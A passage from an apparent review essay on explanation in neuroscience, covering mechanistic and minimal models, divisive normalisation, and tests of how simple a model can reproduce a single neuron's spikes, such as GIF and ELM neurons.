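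Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* arranges models along a continuum. At one end, an ideally complete description would include everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. A mechanism sketch describes some of the parts but leaves gaps. Words such as "encode" and "process" can hide these gaps, because saying that the hippocampus encodes memories does not describe what happens there. At the other end are phenomenal models, which reproduce a system's outputs from its inputs but do not describe what happens in between. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted where the planets would appear in the sky, but its circles do not explain why planets move.

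Craver thinks the original Hodgkin–Huxley model explained little more than Ptolemy's model of the planets did. Hodgkin and Huxley offered it only as a description, and in his view it gradually became an explanation as later researchers discovered how the channels worked. The equations stayed the same, so on this account whether a model explains depends partly on what people know about its variables. Marcel Weber, Kenneth Schaffner and other philosophers have given the 1952 model more credit. Both sides agree on what Hodgkin and Huxley knew, but differ mainly over whether equations can explain before anyone has identified the parts of the mechanism.

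Craver's practical reason for caring about the distinction is that a phenomenal model summarises how a system behaves under observed conditions, while a model of the mechanism also shows when that behaviour would change. He illustrates this with chimpanzees that the psychologist Daniel Povinelli taught to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. The tube had a trap in its floor, and three of the seven animals learned to push from the side that avoided it. When Povinelli turned the tube over, making the trap harmless, they kept avoiding it. Similarly, someone who knows only a neuron's firing-rate curve would not know whether the curve still holds after a drug blocks one of the neuron's channels.

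Mechanists accept that some explanations do not describe a mechanism. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish etiological explanations, which cite earlier causes, from constitutive ones, which cite the parts of a system and their organisation. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why the balloon popped. But it does not explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in mathematical form. An explanation of the expansion has to refer to the gas's molecules.

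Siegel and Craver apply the same distinction to Bayesian models of perception, in which the brain combines sensory evidence with prior expectations. Such a model can explain why John saw a green circle by citing the light on his retina and his past experience, but it cannot explain why his visual system roughly follows Bayes' rule. Critics had thought the mechanists were claiming that Bayesian models explain nothing. Much of the disagreement is resolved once both sides specify which question they are answering.

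### Are more details better?

Kaplan also wrote in 2011 that adding mechanistically relevant details to a model improves the explanation. Critics took this to mean that more details are always better. On that reading, every minimal model would be a stopgap, and the ideal model of a brain would be a copy of it. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, quotes an old remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one.

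Craver and Kaplan answered in 2020 that they had never held the view that more detail always improves an explanation. In their view, only relevant details improve it, and relevance depends on exactly what needs explaining, which they state as a contrast between what happened and some alternative. In a leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron that fires 36 times a second with its leak and 67 times without it, the leak is relevant to why the rate is 36 rather than 67. The shape of the spike does not affect either rate, so adding it to the model would not improve this explanation.

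According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver points out that he already acknowledged in 2006 how unwieldy an ideally complete explanation would be. The notes leave open how to think about an ideal that perhaps nobody should reach. In *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (2016), the mechanist Miłkowski goes further than Craver, arguing that models of brains must be idealised. A model as complex as the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain, a difficulty that modellers call Bonini's paradox.

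Hardly anyone defends the slogan "more details are better", and the argument over it was largely about what Kaplan and Craver had meant. The harder problem is finding out which details are relevant. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that an instruction to describe how things work cannot separate good explanations from bad ones without further constraints.

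Under Craver's criterion of mutual manipulability, a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and engaging the whole in its activity changes the part. Siegel and Craver concede that such tests can mislead. A brain region may become active whenever someone recalls a memory, but only because it receives signals from the region that does the recalling. Removing a region may abolish recall because the operation causes swelling in neighbouring tissue. Stimulating a region may bring back complete memories because the activity spreads to its neighbours. Deleting a channel from a detailed neuron model can mislead in a similar way, since the model may fail only because its builders tuned the rest of it with that channel in place.

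Philosophers have not agreed on a better criterion. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) considers mutual manipulability conceptually unsound and instead defends the No De-Coupling theory, named for the idea that nobody can change what a whole does without changing at least one of its parts.

A rule that admits only relevant details also leaves open how far down an explanation should go. If potassium channels help to explain the spike, then the folded protein helps to explain the channel, and the protein's atoms help to explain the fold, so all of these are relevant in some sense. Siegel and Craver list as an open question whether all constitutive explanations end in fundamental physics or some end at an intermediate level. A modeller who stops at the channel is following the custom of the field and has no general principle to cite.

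Philosophers who praise abstraction mean different things by it. Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, distinguishes four varieties and calls the apparent consensus in its favour illusory. Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, asks where an explanation should omit details. He splits the explanation of an event into a basis, the particular facts, and a link, the general statement that connects those facts to the event.

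Suppose Bob coughs at a concert and annoys the conductor, who dislikes all coughing. The best link is "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers more cases than the same statement about Bob. But "Bob coughed" is a better basis than "someone coughed", because it carries more information. For a neuron, the link might be that any Type I cell fires slowly when its input is just above the level needed to make it fire. The basis would then include everything known about this particular cell, including the channels that make it Type I.

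Bradley also warns against describing a thing only by its effects. The claim that cyanide kills is more informative than the claim that poison kills, because a poison is by definition harmful. Craver makes much the same complaint about "encode" and "process". Bradley's proposal seems right for single events, and it removes the apparent conflict between wanting detail and wanting generality. But he sets aside how to explain general laws, and the strongest case for minimal models concerns general patterns.

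### Why different systems behave alike

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) starts from the fact that very different systems can behave alike on a large scale. One of its examples is the lattice gas, a computer model in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to a few rules. No real fluid works like this, but when averaged over many particles, the lattice gas flows along a pipe as water does, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

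Batterman and Rice hold that the model explains the flow because of a further argument, which shows why the details that distinguish one fluid from another make no difference. They reject the usual account, that the model explains the flow because it shares the important features of water. In physics, this further argument often uses a procedure that repeatedly discards small-scale detail and tracks what is left. Descriptions of many different systems converge on the same result, and these systems form a universality class. A minimal model is a very simple member of the class. Once physicists have shown that it belongs, they can study it in place of the others.

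Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections to Batterman and Rice's proposal. First, the lattice gas seems to help explain water but not the reverse, and membership of the same class can't account for this difference because it is a symmetrical relation. Second, he argues that the proposal threatens to collapse into the account it is meant to replace, because fluids behave alike as a result of features they share, such as the conservation of momentum in collisions. Third, he denies Batterman and Rice's claim that anyone who appeals to common features must also explain why those features are so common.

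*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice against all three objections. It argues that Lange has mistaken what needs explaining, because he treats the minimal model as an explanation of some particular target, such as water, while Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many physically different systems. This weakens the objection about asymmetry, because nobody is then using the lattice gas alone to explain water. It is less effective against the second objection, since the details stop mattering only for systems that share certain properties. The two sides could agree on all the physics and still disagree about whether the explanation lies in the shared properties or in the proof that the others don't matter.

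Ross applies the idea to neurons. In 1948 Hodgkin described Type I firing in crab neurons, and researchers have since found it in rat hippocampal cells, crustacean motor neurons and most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly in their ion channels. More than 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels exist, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen kinds of channel.

Ross argues that an account of a rat neuron's channels can explain why that neuron fires as it does, but not why neurons with very different channels, such as the crab's, fire in the same way. In her view, the explanation for this shared behavior comes from Ermentrout and Kopell's proof that models with the same kind of onset all reduce to the theta model. She concedes that the theta model alone might only describe Type I firing, but argues that it explains the firing when combined with the steps that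 derive it from many detailed models.

She also argues that the theta model fails 3M. It has one variable, θ, which represents where the cell is in its cycle of rest, threshold and spike, and one parameter for the input. Neither stands for a component of the cell. A mechanist could answer that θ is a rescaled voltage near the onset of firing, and that voltage is a property of the cell. The model might then pass under Kaplan's one-variable reading. Whether it passes depends on how strictly one reads 3M, and the answer would not change any claim about neurons.

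The proof applies only to cells in which rest and threshold merge on the path of the spike, and it doesn't explain why so many cells are like that. The same currents can produce either type of firing, so these cells need the right channels in suitable proportions. Why crabs and rats both have these proportions is a question about development and evolution, and answering it will require the biological details that the theta model omits.

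### One computation, many circuits

In 2014 the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta distinguished two kinds of minimal model in neuroscience. An A-minimal model keeps only the causes that make a difference. The Hodgkin–Huxley model is A-minimal when researchers use it for many kinds of neuron, and it explains by capturing what those neurons share. An I-minimal model leaves out most of the biology. It describes what a neuron or population computes and helps explain why that computation is useful. Such models resemble the interpretive models in Dayan and Abbott's textbook. Chirimuuta noted that Kaplan had cited the textbook's descriptive and mechanistic types but not the interpretive type.

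Her main example is divisive normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of a pool of neighbouring neurons. The neuroscientists Matteo Carandini and David Heeger proposed in 2012 that it is a canonical neural computation, a standard operation that brains use in many places. It was first worked out for cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to striped patterns at a preferred orientation. If c is the pattern's contrast, the difference between its light and dark stripes as a percentage, then the response as a fraction of its maximum is

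R = cⁿ / (σⁿ + cⁿ)

The cⁿ on top is the cell's own drive, and the cⁿ underneath comes from the pool. The exponent n sets how steeply the response rises, and σ is the contrast that gives half the maximum. Let n be 2 and σ be 10%. A pattern of 20% contrast gives

20² / (10² + 20²) = 400/500 = 0.80

of the maximum. Now add a second pattern, a mask, of the same contrast but at right angles to the first. The cell doesn't respond to the mask, but other cells in the pool do, so the mask adds 400 to the bottom of the fraction only:

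400 / (100 + 400 + 400) = 0.44

A pattern that has no effect on the cell by itself has cut its response almost in half.

The pool also keeps the cell selective. Take an orientation that drives the cell a quarter as strongly as its preferred one, and compare normalisation with a simpler model in which each cell saturates under its own drive and there is no pool:

| Model | Orientation | Response at 20% contrast | Response at 80% contrast |
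|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation by a pool | preferred | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Normalisation by a pool | weaker | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Saturation without a pool | preferred | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Saturation without a pool | weaker | 0.50 | 0.94 |

With a pool, the model cell responds four times as strongly to its preferred orientation as to the weaker one at every contrast. Without the pool, its responses to the two are nearly equal at high contrast. Real cells in the visual cortex keep their preference as contrast rises, and mechanists and their critics agree that the pool is therefore needed to fit the recordings.

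Many biological mechanisms could perform the division, because the equation requires only that pool activity reduce the effect of the cell's input in a certain proportion. One candidate is inhibition that opens channels in the cell's membrane. When a steady current I enters a passive cell, the voltage settles at I/g above rest, where g is the membrane's total conductance. If pool activity adds a conductance g_pool to the cell's own conductance g₀ without itself pushing the voltage up or down, the voltage settles at I/(g₀ + g_pool) above rest, which has the same form as the normalisation equation.

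Depletion of transmitter at synapses could produce a similar result without inhibition. A synapse has a limited stock of transmitter, and when signals arrive at a steady rate r, the fraction still available is about 1/(1 + kr), where k is a constant. The signal that gets through is proportional to r/(1 + kr). The fibres that bring visual signals into the cortex respond to patterns at nearly all orientations, so a mask would deplete the same synapses. A drug that blocks inhibition should abolish the division if inhibition causes it, but not if depletion does.

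Chirimuuta concluded that studying the mechanism in any one area does little to explain why normalisation occurs in so many. She looked instead to efficient coding, an idea the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961. Neurons can fire only so fast, and spikes use energy, so a sensory system should fit as much information as it can into its responses. Each neuron should use its whole range of firing rates evenly, and different neurons should not carry the same information. In natural images, a high-contrast patch excites all the nearby cells together, whatever their preferred orientation. Normalisation divides each cell's response by the activity of the pool, which removes much of this shared variation, so each response carries more new information.

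Shawn Olsen and colleagues tested normalisation in the fruit fly's sense of smell in 2010. They simulated 24 of the fly's roughly 50 types of olfactory neuron, representing each neuron's response as a single number, and varied the strength of the normalisation. Normalisation made the responses more independent of one another and strengthened weak responses to particular odours. Recordings from the fly showed a similar increase in independence. The simulation had no dendrites, channels or spikes, yet the researchers could use it to work out what would happen if the normalisation were weaker. Mechanists themselves treat the ability to answer such what-if questions as a mark of explanation.

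*Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects Chirimuuta's conclusion. Even if different circuits carry out the same computation, each may still have a mechanistic explanation. Siegel and Craver's distinction gives mechanists another reply. If normalisation is common because it saves energy or transmits more information, then evolution or learning must have favoured it for that reason, which is an etiological explanation. Chirimuuta herself compares efficient coding to explanations in evolutionary biology. In *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, Brun compares her account and Ross's with those of the mechanists, and finds that many, though not all, accounts of computational explanation can meet the same criteria as causal explanations.

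Whether to call efficient coding a distinct kind of explanation is mostly a question of terminology, but it takes evidence to establish whether it is true of a given brain area. Neuroscientists have proposed at least half a dozen uses for normalisation, including sharper selectivity, easier discrimination between stimuli and picking a single winner among competing responses. An experimenter would therefore need to show not only that normalisation would reduce repetition, but also that its measured strength in that area is close to what efficient coding predicts and differs from what the rival proposals predict.

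### Mistaking the model for the brain

In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), Chirimuuta is more cautious about simple models. She argues that neuroscientists have to simplify because the brain is too complex to understand otherwise, but warns that they may forget they have done so and commit the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", which is confusing a model with the thing it represents. She mainly criticizes the view that artificial neural networks are literal, if simplified, representations of brains, and prefers to treat them as partial analogies.

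Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, doubts that simplification has such large consequences. A tourist map is inaccurate, yet it shows a city's landmarks in roughly the right places. She asks what measure shows that cognition must be "very different" from how a neural network depicts it. Chirimuuta replied with examples. The units in these networks are point neurons, although a neuron's shape affects its function. Learning in the brain involves much more than changes in the strength of synapses, and the networks don't attempt to model neuromodulation. Experiments can check each of these claims, but a list of differences is not yet the measure Figdor asked for, since a map also differs from its city in many ways.

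They also disagree about whether one unified theory could ever explain how the brain produces cognition. Chirimuuta thinks it couldn't, because people cannot make sense of relationships that need more than about ten dimensions to depict, and the brain activity behind ordinary behaviour probably needs more. Her argument combines a factual claim about brain activity with a decision to count a theory as an explanation only if people can understand it. Figdor isn't convinced that understanding should be a requirement. Thompson, whose position is closer to Figdor's, holds that the truth of an explanation doesn't depend on whether scientists find it intelligible, and that a theory that baffles one generation may be clear to the next. Even if recordings showed that the activity needs fifty dimensions, Figdor and Chirimuuta could still disagree about whether a fifty-dimensional theory explained anything.

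Chirimuuta's boldest claim is that the laws of nature prevent a model on a standard digital computer from reproducing the general intelligence and sentience of animals. Her premise is that structure and function depend on each other in living things, as when a protein works only because of how it folds. Figdor accepts that current models are deficient but sees no argument that every possible model must be. Normalisation is hard to reconcile with the premise, since membrane channels and synapses weakened by repeated use are very different structures, yet both can divide a neuron's response by the activity of a pool of neurons. Chirimuuta allows that a model may copy brain function "in a very gross way" without copying the tissue. The disagreement is then about which functions different structures can produce, as with normalisation, and which depend on a particular structure, as with the folded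 protein. Researchers can only find that out one function at a time.

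## How simple a model can stand in for one neuron

Researchers can test whether a simple model turns input into spikes as a neuron does. In an injection test, an experimenter passes a fluctuating current into the cell body of a living neuron, gives the same current to a model, and compares their spikes. In a surrogate test, a biophysically detailed model takes the place of the living neuron. It receives input on its dendrites, and researchers look for a smaller model that reproduces its output. Point neurons do well in injection tests but badly in surrogate tests, where the smallest successful models so far have about 5,000 adjustable parameters.

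### Predicting the spikes of a living cell

The plain LIF neuron cannot adapt, so researchers usually test an extended version, the generalised integrate-and-fire (GIF) model. Pozzorini, Mensi and colleagues (2015), in *Automated High-Throughput Characterization of Single Neurons by Means of Simplified Spiking Models*, define it with three equations:

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) − Σ η(s) + I

θ = θ₀ + Σ γ(s)

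λ = λ₀ e^((V − θ)/Δ)

The first equation is the LIF equation, written with the membrane's leak conductance g, plus a current η that follows each spike and usually holds the voltage down. The second makes the threshold θ jump after each spike and then recover, much as in the model that Kobayashi and Kitano derived from potassium currents. Both sums run over past spikes, and s is the time since each one. The third replaces the sharp threshold with a probability of spiking per unit of time, λ, which rises steeply as the voltage approaches and passes θ. Spike timing is almost deterministic when Δ is small and becomes more random as Δ grows.

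Pozzorini and colleagues fitted the model to ten layer 5 pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse cortex. They injected 100 seconds of rapidly fluctuating current into each cell, strong enough to make it fire about ten times a second. From the voltage between spikes they calculated the membrane's properties and the shape of η. They then chose the threshold's parameters to make the recorded spikes as probable as possible. Fitting the shapes of η and γ to the recording takes many parameters. The version they used to check their method had 59, whereas a LIF neuron has about five.

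In the fitted models, η decayed slowly, and no single time constant described its decay. The threshold stayed raised for several hundred milliseconds after a spike, while the membrane time constant was only about 21 ms. Past spikes therefore affected these cells for far longer than the membrane time constant could explain.

#### The score Md*

To test the fitted models, the researchers injected a new 10-second current into each cell nine times. They repeated it because a neuron doesn't produce exactly the same spikes twice, and it would be unfair to penalise a model for missing spikes that the cell itself doesn't reliably repeat. The score Md* takes this into account:

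Md* = 2n_dm / (n_dd + n_mm)

Here n_dm is the average number of spikes that coincide, to within 4 ms, between a recording and a run of the model. The corresponding number is n_dd for two recordings of the same cell and n_mm for two runs of the model.

Suppose the cell fires 100 spikes in each trial, and 80 of them recur when the experimenter repeats the current. Between runs of the model, 70 spikes recur, and 60 of the model's spikes coincide with the cell's. The score is (2 × 60)/(80 + 70) = 0.8, although the model matched only 60 of the cell's 100 spikes. A score of 1 means that the model predicts the cell as well as the cell's own variability allows.

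The formula doesn't subtract chance coincidences. If a model fired at random ten times a second, about 8 of its 100 spikes would fall within 4 ms of one of the cell's spikes. Its score in this example would be 16/(80 + 8), or about 0.18, so a model with a low score may be doing little better than chance.

The GIF model scored 0.79 on average across the ten cells. It also accounted for 80% of the variation in voltage between spikes when the researchers forced its spikes to occur at the recorded times. A generalised linear model, a statistical formula that converts past input and past spikes into a probability of firing, scored 0.81 even though it has no membrane voltage. A good spike score is therefore weak evidence that the parts of a model correspond to parts of the cell, and the GIF model's voltage predictions are better evidence.

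### A threshold that depends on voltage

The currents in that test all had similar statistics. Mensi, Hagens and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced Sensitivity to Rapid Input Fluctuations by Nonlinear Threshold Dynamics*, recorded from six layer 5 neurons while varying the average current and the size of its fluctuations separately. In a LIF neuron, rapid fluctuations have little effect on the firing rate once the average current is strong enough to cause firing by itself. In the recorded neurons, larger fluctuations raised the rate at every depolarising average current they tested. The time over which the neurons effectively summed their input also shrank, from about 27 ms at weak average currents to 5 ms at strong ones. The membrane became leakier, which explained only part of this change.

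Mensi and colleagues attributed the rest to sodium channels. When the voltage stays raised, some of these channels inactivate (the variable h in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations), so the cell needs a higher voltage to start a spike. They added this effect by letting the resting threshold θ₀ follow the voltage:

τ dθ₀/dt = −θ₀ + A + f(V)

A is a constant and τ is about 9 ms. The function f is nearly flat at low voltages. Above roughly −60 to −55 mV it steepens, until the threshold rises by about 1 mV for each additional millivolt of membrane potential.

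In that upper range, a slow 10 mV rise in voltage brings the cell hardly any closer to firing, because the threshold also rises by 10 mV. But 2 ms after a sudden 10 mV jump, the threshold has risen by only about 2 mV, so the voltage is about 8 mV closer to it. The cell therefore responds to fast changes and largely ignores slow ones.

The shape of f has independent support. Mensi and colleagues first fitted f to the recordings without assuming its shape. The fitted curve closely matched one that other researchers had derived from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and a model using the derived curve fitted just as well. The voltage at which the threshold begins to move also agreed with earlier measurements of sodium channels. The evidence that sodium channels are responsible is still indirect, because it comes from this agreement rather than from experiments that altered the channels.

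The benefit of the new threshold depended on which recordings the researchers used for fitting:

| Recordings used for fitting | GIF model, Md* | GIF model with voltage-dependent threshold, Md* |
|---|---|---|
| Current with the same statistics as the test current | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Short currents with many different averages and fluctuation sizes | 0.49 | 0.75 |

The GIF model did worse after fitting to the more varied data because no single setting of its parameters suited all the conditions. Increasing Δ, the model's randomness, was the fitting procedure's only way to account for spikes that the model could not explain. With the varied data, Δ was 2.74 mV for the GIF model and 0.59 mV for the model with the extra mechanism. The voltage therefore has to rise by 6.3 mV to make a spike ten times as likely in the GIF model, compared with 1.4 mV in the other model. Much of the neuron's apparent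 noise came from the GIF model's lack of the extra mechanism.

Pozzorini and colleagues' score of 0.79 therefore applies to the range of currents they used. The same GIF neuron may be less accurate in a network, where its average input may vary widely.

### One potassium current in serotonin neurons

Pyramidal neurons may also be unusually easy to imitate. *Temporal derivative computation in the dorsal raphe network* (Harkin, Lynn and colleagues, 2023) applied the GIF model to the dorsal raphe nucleus, a region of the mouse brainstem whose neurons send serotonin to much of the brain. The model scored 0.78 on pyramidal neurons from the prefrontal cortex but only 0.35 on the serotonin neurons.

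The serotonin neurons have a strong A-type potassium current, which the GIF model lacks. When the voltage rises, the current switches on within about 7 ms and then shuts off over about 40 ms. While it flows, it delays the first spike. It is strongest when the cell starts from a low voltage, because at higher voltages some of the channels are already inactivated.

Adding just the A-type current, with properties measured in the same type of cell, raised the score to 0.48. A version with a voltage-dependent threshold instead scored 0.54, which was not significantly better. The A-type current gave no improvement in the prefrontal cells, where it is not prominent at the cell body. Its importance varies with the type of cell, so no general list of necessary details could settle whether to include it.

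Harkin and colleagues simulated groups of neurons drawn from their fitted models to see how the A-type current affects a population. When they suddenly increased the input, the population of serotonin neurons fired strongly for about a tenth of a second and then settled at a lower rate. Removing the current made the early burst much larger but hardly changed the later rate.

The researchers then increased the input steadily, at different speeds. The population's peak firing rate was nearly proportional to how fast the input rose, mainly because the neurons adapted strongly, so it signalled the input's rate of change. With the A-type current in place, this relationship held only if the cells were already receiving some background input, which partly inactivated the current. Without the A-type current, it also held when the cells started from rest. A modeller who left the current out would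 therefore conclude that the population computes a rate of change from rest, which it does not do in the fuller model.

The same simulations included the raphe's inhibitory neurons, which vary a good deal in how readily they fire. With realistic variation, their inhibition divided the serotonin neurons' response to input. When the inhibitory neurons all had identical parameters, their inhibition largely subtracted from the early part of the response.

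These population results come from simulations, and the neuron models they use still miss many of the cells' spikes. Near body temperature, the early response to a sudden input was about twice as strong as the later one, compared with 3.4 times in the main experiments. In simulations based on these warmer recordings, the population still signalled the rate of change.

### Why current at the cell body misses the dendrites

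Every injection test described so far delivers current to the cell body. In a brain, most input arrives through thousands of synapses on the dendrites, and the cell body receives what remains after the branches have combined it. The tests skip that step. The dendrites still affect the recording, because current leaks into them and spikes can travel back along them. But the tests don't activate synapses together on a branch, so they cannot show whether the neuron's response depends on where those synapses are.

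Pozzorini and colleagues also ran their test on a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, published by Etay Hay and colleagues in 2011. The simulated cell has a full dendritic tree with active channels and can produce calcium spikes in its upper branches. The GIF model scored 0.80 on it, almost exactly its score on living neurons. A point neuron can thus pass an injection test on a cell whose dendrites are known to be active, but the study did not cover input to the dendrites.

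### Imitating a cell that receives input on its dendrites

Tests of whether a simple model can stand in for a neuron use a simulated neuron as the target, because experimenters can't yet control every synapse on a living neuron while recording its output. In a simulation, all the inputs are known and the supply of data is unlimited.

In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel published an influential simplified model of a single neuron. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi, 2023) describes it as a small artificial neural network with two layers. Each unit in the first layer represents a dendritic branch, and it adds up the branch's inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. The output unit represents the cell body, and it adds up the results from the branches and applies a threshold.

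Suppose a dendritic branch with n active inputs contributes 1/(1 + e^(8−n)). Ten inputs on one branch contribute 0.88, but the same ten split evenly between two branches contribute less than 0.1 in total. A point neuron would respond the same way in both cases.

Surrogates of this generation predicted a cell's average firing rate but not the timing of its spikes. In a 2021 study, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to predict the timing to within a millisecond. The study is reprinted as the first chapter of Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). The researchers used the same layer 5 cell model by Hay and colleagues, with excitatory and inhibitory synapses spread over the whole dendritic tree, and simulated more than 200 hours of its response to random input. They then trained temporal convolutional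 networks, which apply a series of learned filters to a stretch of recent input, to predict whether the cell would spike in each millisecond.

The researchers scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the network rated a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell spiked as more likely to contain a spike than a randomly chosen millisecond in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They counted 0.991 as good enough.

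That threshold is less strict than it sounds, because spikes are rare. A cell that fires once a second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. A network that wrongly predicts a spike in 1% of those silent milliseconds produces about ten false spikes for each real one, yet its AUC can still exceed 0.99.

As a check, Beniaguev, Segev and London first applied the method to a simple integrate-and-fire neuron. A network with one hidden unit was enough, and its learned weights revealed the neuron's membrane time constant. The method therefore finds a small network when the target is simple. For the detailed cell, the networks that reached 0.991 had five to eight layers. The one the researchers analysed most closely had seven layers of 128 channels each and used the last 153 ms of input.

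Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, which are found at many excitatory synapses. They pass much current only when the sending cell has released its transmitter and the local voltage is already raised, so one synapse's effect depends on whether its neighbours are active. The current lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, given 43 ms of input, reached the same standard. They had also increased the input to keep the cell firing at its usual rate, so the two versions differed in input as well as receptors.

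Two further comparisons support the role of NMDA receptors. Strengthening the NMDA current in steps made the cell harder to imitate, though each step added less difficulty than the last. Restricting the synapses to smaller parts of the dendritic tree made the cell easier to imitate. Even without NMDA receptors, the cell was harder to imitate than the integrate-and-fire neuron, so the tree and its other channels also contribute to the difficulty.

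### From 10 million parameters to 8,000

Beniaguev and his colleagues called the size of their seven-layer network an upper bound on the size needed, since they had tried only two kinds of network and training might have missed a smaller solution. They also suggested that the bound might be fairly tight, because their method had found the simple solution for the integrate-and-fire neuron. Their result nevertheless encouraged the stronger idea that one cortical neuron is equivalent to a deep neural network.

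The size of the convolutional network turned out to be a very loose upper bound on the size of model needed, at least as a count of parameters. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, trained other kinds of model on the same simulated data. The convolutional network needed about 10 million parameters to reach an AUC of 0.991. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a standard design that carries information forward from one time step to the next, needed 266,000. The paper's Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron needed 53,000, and a version with branches needed about 8,000.

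The ELM neuron works in steps of one millisecond. Each incoming spike leaves a trace that fades over about 5 ms. A small network with one hidden layer takes in all the traces, together with the neuron's current state, and proposes a change to that state. The state consists of about 20 numbers called memory units. Each follows the rule

m_new = κ·m_old + c(1 − κ)·(proposed change)

where κ = e^(−1/τ), τ is that unit's time constant in milliseconds, and c is a fixed scaling factor. A weighted sum of the memory units then gives the cell's voltage and the probability of a spike. With a single memory unit and no hidden layer, this would be close to a LIF neuron without a reset.

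Much of the reduction in size comes from carrying a state forward. A convolutional network has no state, so every millisecond it must recompute the cell's condition from the last 150 ms of input. Some of its depth and most of its parameters are probably needed for this recomputation, not because the neuron is complex.

About 51,000 of the ELM neuron's 53,000 parameters are connections between the simulated cell's 1,278 inputs and the 40 units of the hidden layer. The branched version first groups neighbouring inputs into 45 branches and adds them up within each one, using 4,500 synaptic weights (100 contacts per branch). The hidden layer then receives 45 sums instead of 1,278 inputs.

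| Surrogate | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LIF neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| ELM neuron with one memory unit and no hidden layer | 1,286 | 0.926 |
| Smallest successful branched ELM neuron | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Standard branched ELM neuron | 8,104 | above 0.991 |
| ELM neuron | about 53,000 | above 0.991 |
| LSTM network | about 266,000 | above 0.991 |
| Convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 |

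Spieler and colleagues suspect that their fitted LIF neurons stayed below threshold throughout, so the LIF neuron's low score may reflect a poor fit as well as a poor model. The one-unit ELM neuron has no threshold, so it can't fail this way, but it scored only slightly better.

#### What the ablations found

Spieler and colleagues removed or shrank parts of the ELM neuron to measure what each contributed. Accuracy fell when the model had fewer than 10 to 20 memory units. Most simple neuron models have only one or two variables. Accuracy also fell considerably when they removed the hidden layer, so that inputs could only add. The model needed some memory units with a time constant of about 25 ms, which is typical of cortical membranes, and it still performed well when all of them had that time constant.

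The grouping of inputs also mattered. Neighbouring inputs in the data were usually neighbours on the same dendrite, and the branched version lost accuracy when the researchers ignored that order. This version adds inputs linearly within each branch and combines the branches nonlinearly, much like the model Poirazi, Brannon and Mel proposed in 2003. The main difference is its memory, which the 2003 model didn't need because it predicted only average firing rates.

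These ablations show which features a compact model needs to imitate a neuron, but they do not identify parts of the neuron. Spieler and colleagues point out that the model does not explain the neuron's mechanisms. Its 20 memory units do not correspond to 20 measurable quantities in the cell, and a different standard for a good fit would change their number. The comparison with and without NMDA receptors is more reliable in one respect, because it changed the simulated biology and used the same kind of network to measure both versions. It therefore supports a claim about relative complexity, even though the absolute size of the networks was misleading.

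### A simulation as the target

A surrogate that reproduces the simulated cell perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes, and detailed layer 5 models do poorly outside the problems they were built for. In injection tests, Pozzorini and colleagues extracted a membrane time constant of 6.7 ms from the simulated cell by Hay and colleagues, against an average of 20.9 ms for their ten mouse neurons. The simulated cell represents a rat neuron, so the two need not agree exactly, but a threefold difference would change how long inputs add up.

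Beniaguev's seven-layer network was trained on random inputs, but it still predicted the simulated cell well, without retraining, when inputs were clustered on a few branches or arrived in synchrony. Its accuracy therefore does not depend heavily on the random training input, though this does not show that the simulated cell resembles a living one.

Researchers disagree about whether living dendrites operate as separately as simulated ones. According to Makarov and colleagues, early simulations and work on tissue slices suggested that branches are largely independent, while recent recordings in living animals suggest that isolated events in single branches are much rarer. They also describe a 2019 modelling study by Willem Wybo and colleagues in which pyramidal neurons had far fewer functional units than branches. If the branches mostly act together with the cell body, a living neuron may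 be easier to imitate than the simulated one. Experiments on tissue have recorded dendritic spikes directly, but they do not by themselves show how often the spikes occur separately in normal behaviour.

All the parameter counts in the table could also be too low for a neuron that learns. The simulated cell's synapses and channels have fixed properties, whereas those of a living neuron change with experience and neuromodulation.

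### Estimates of the brain's computing power

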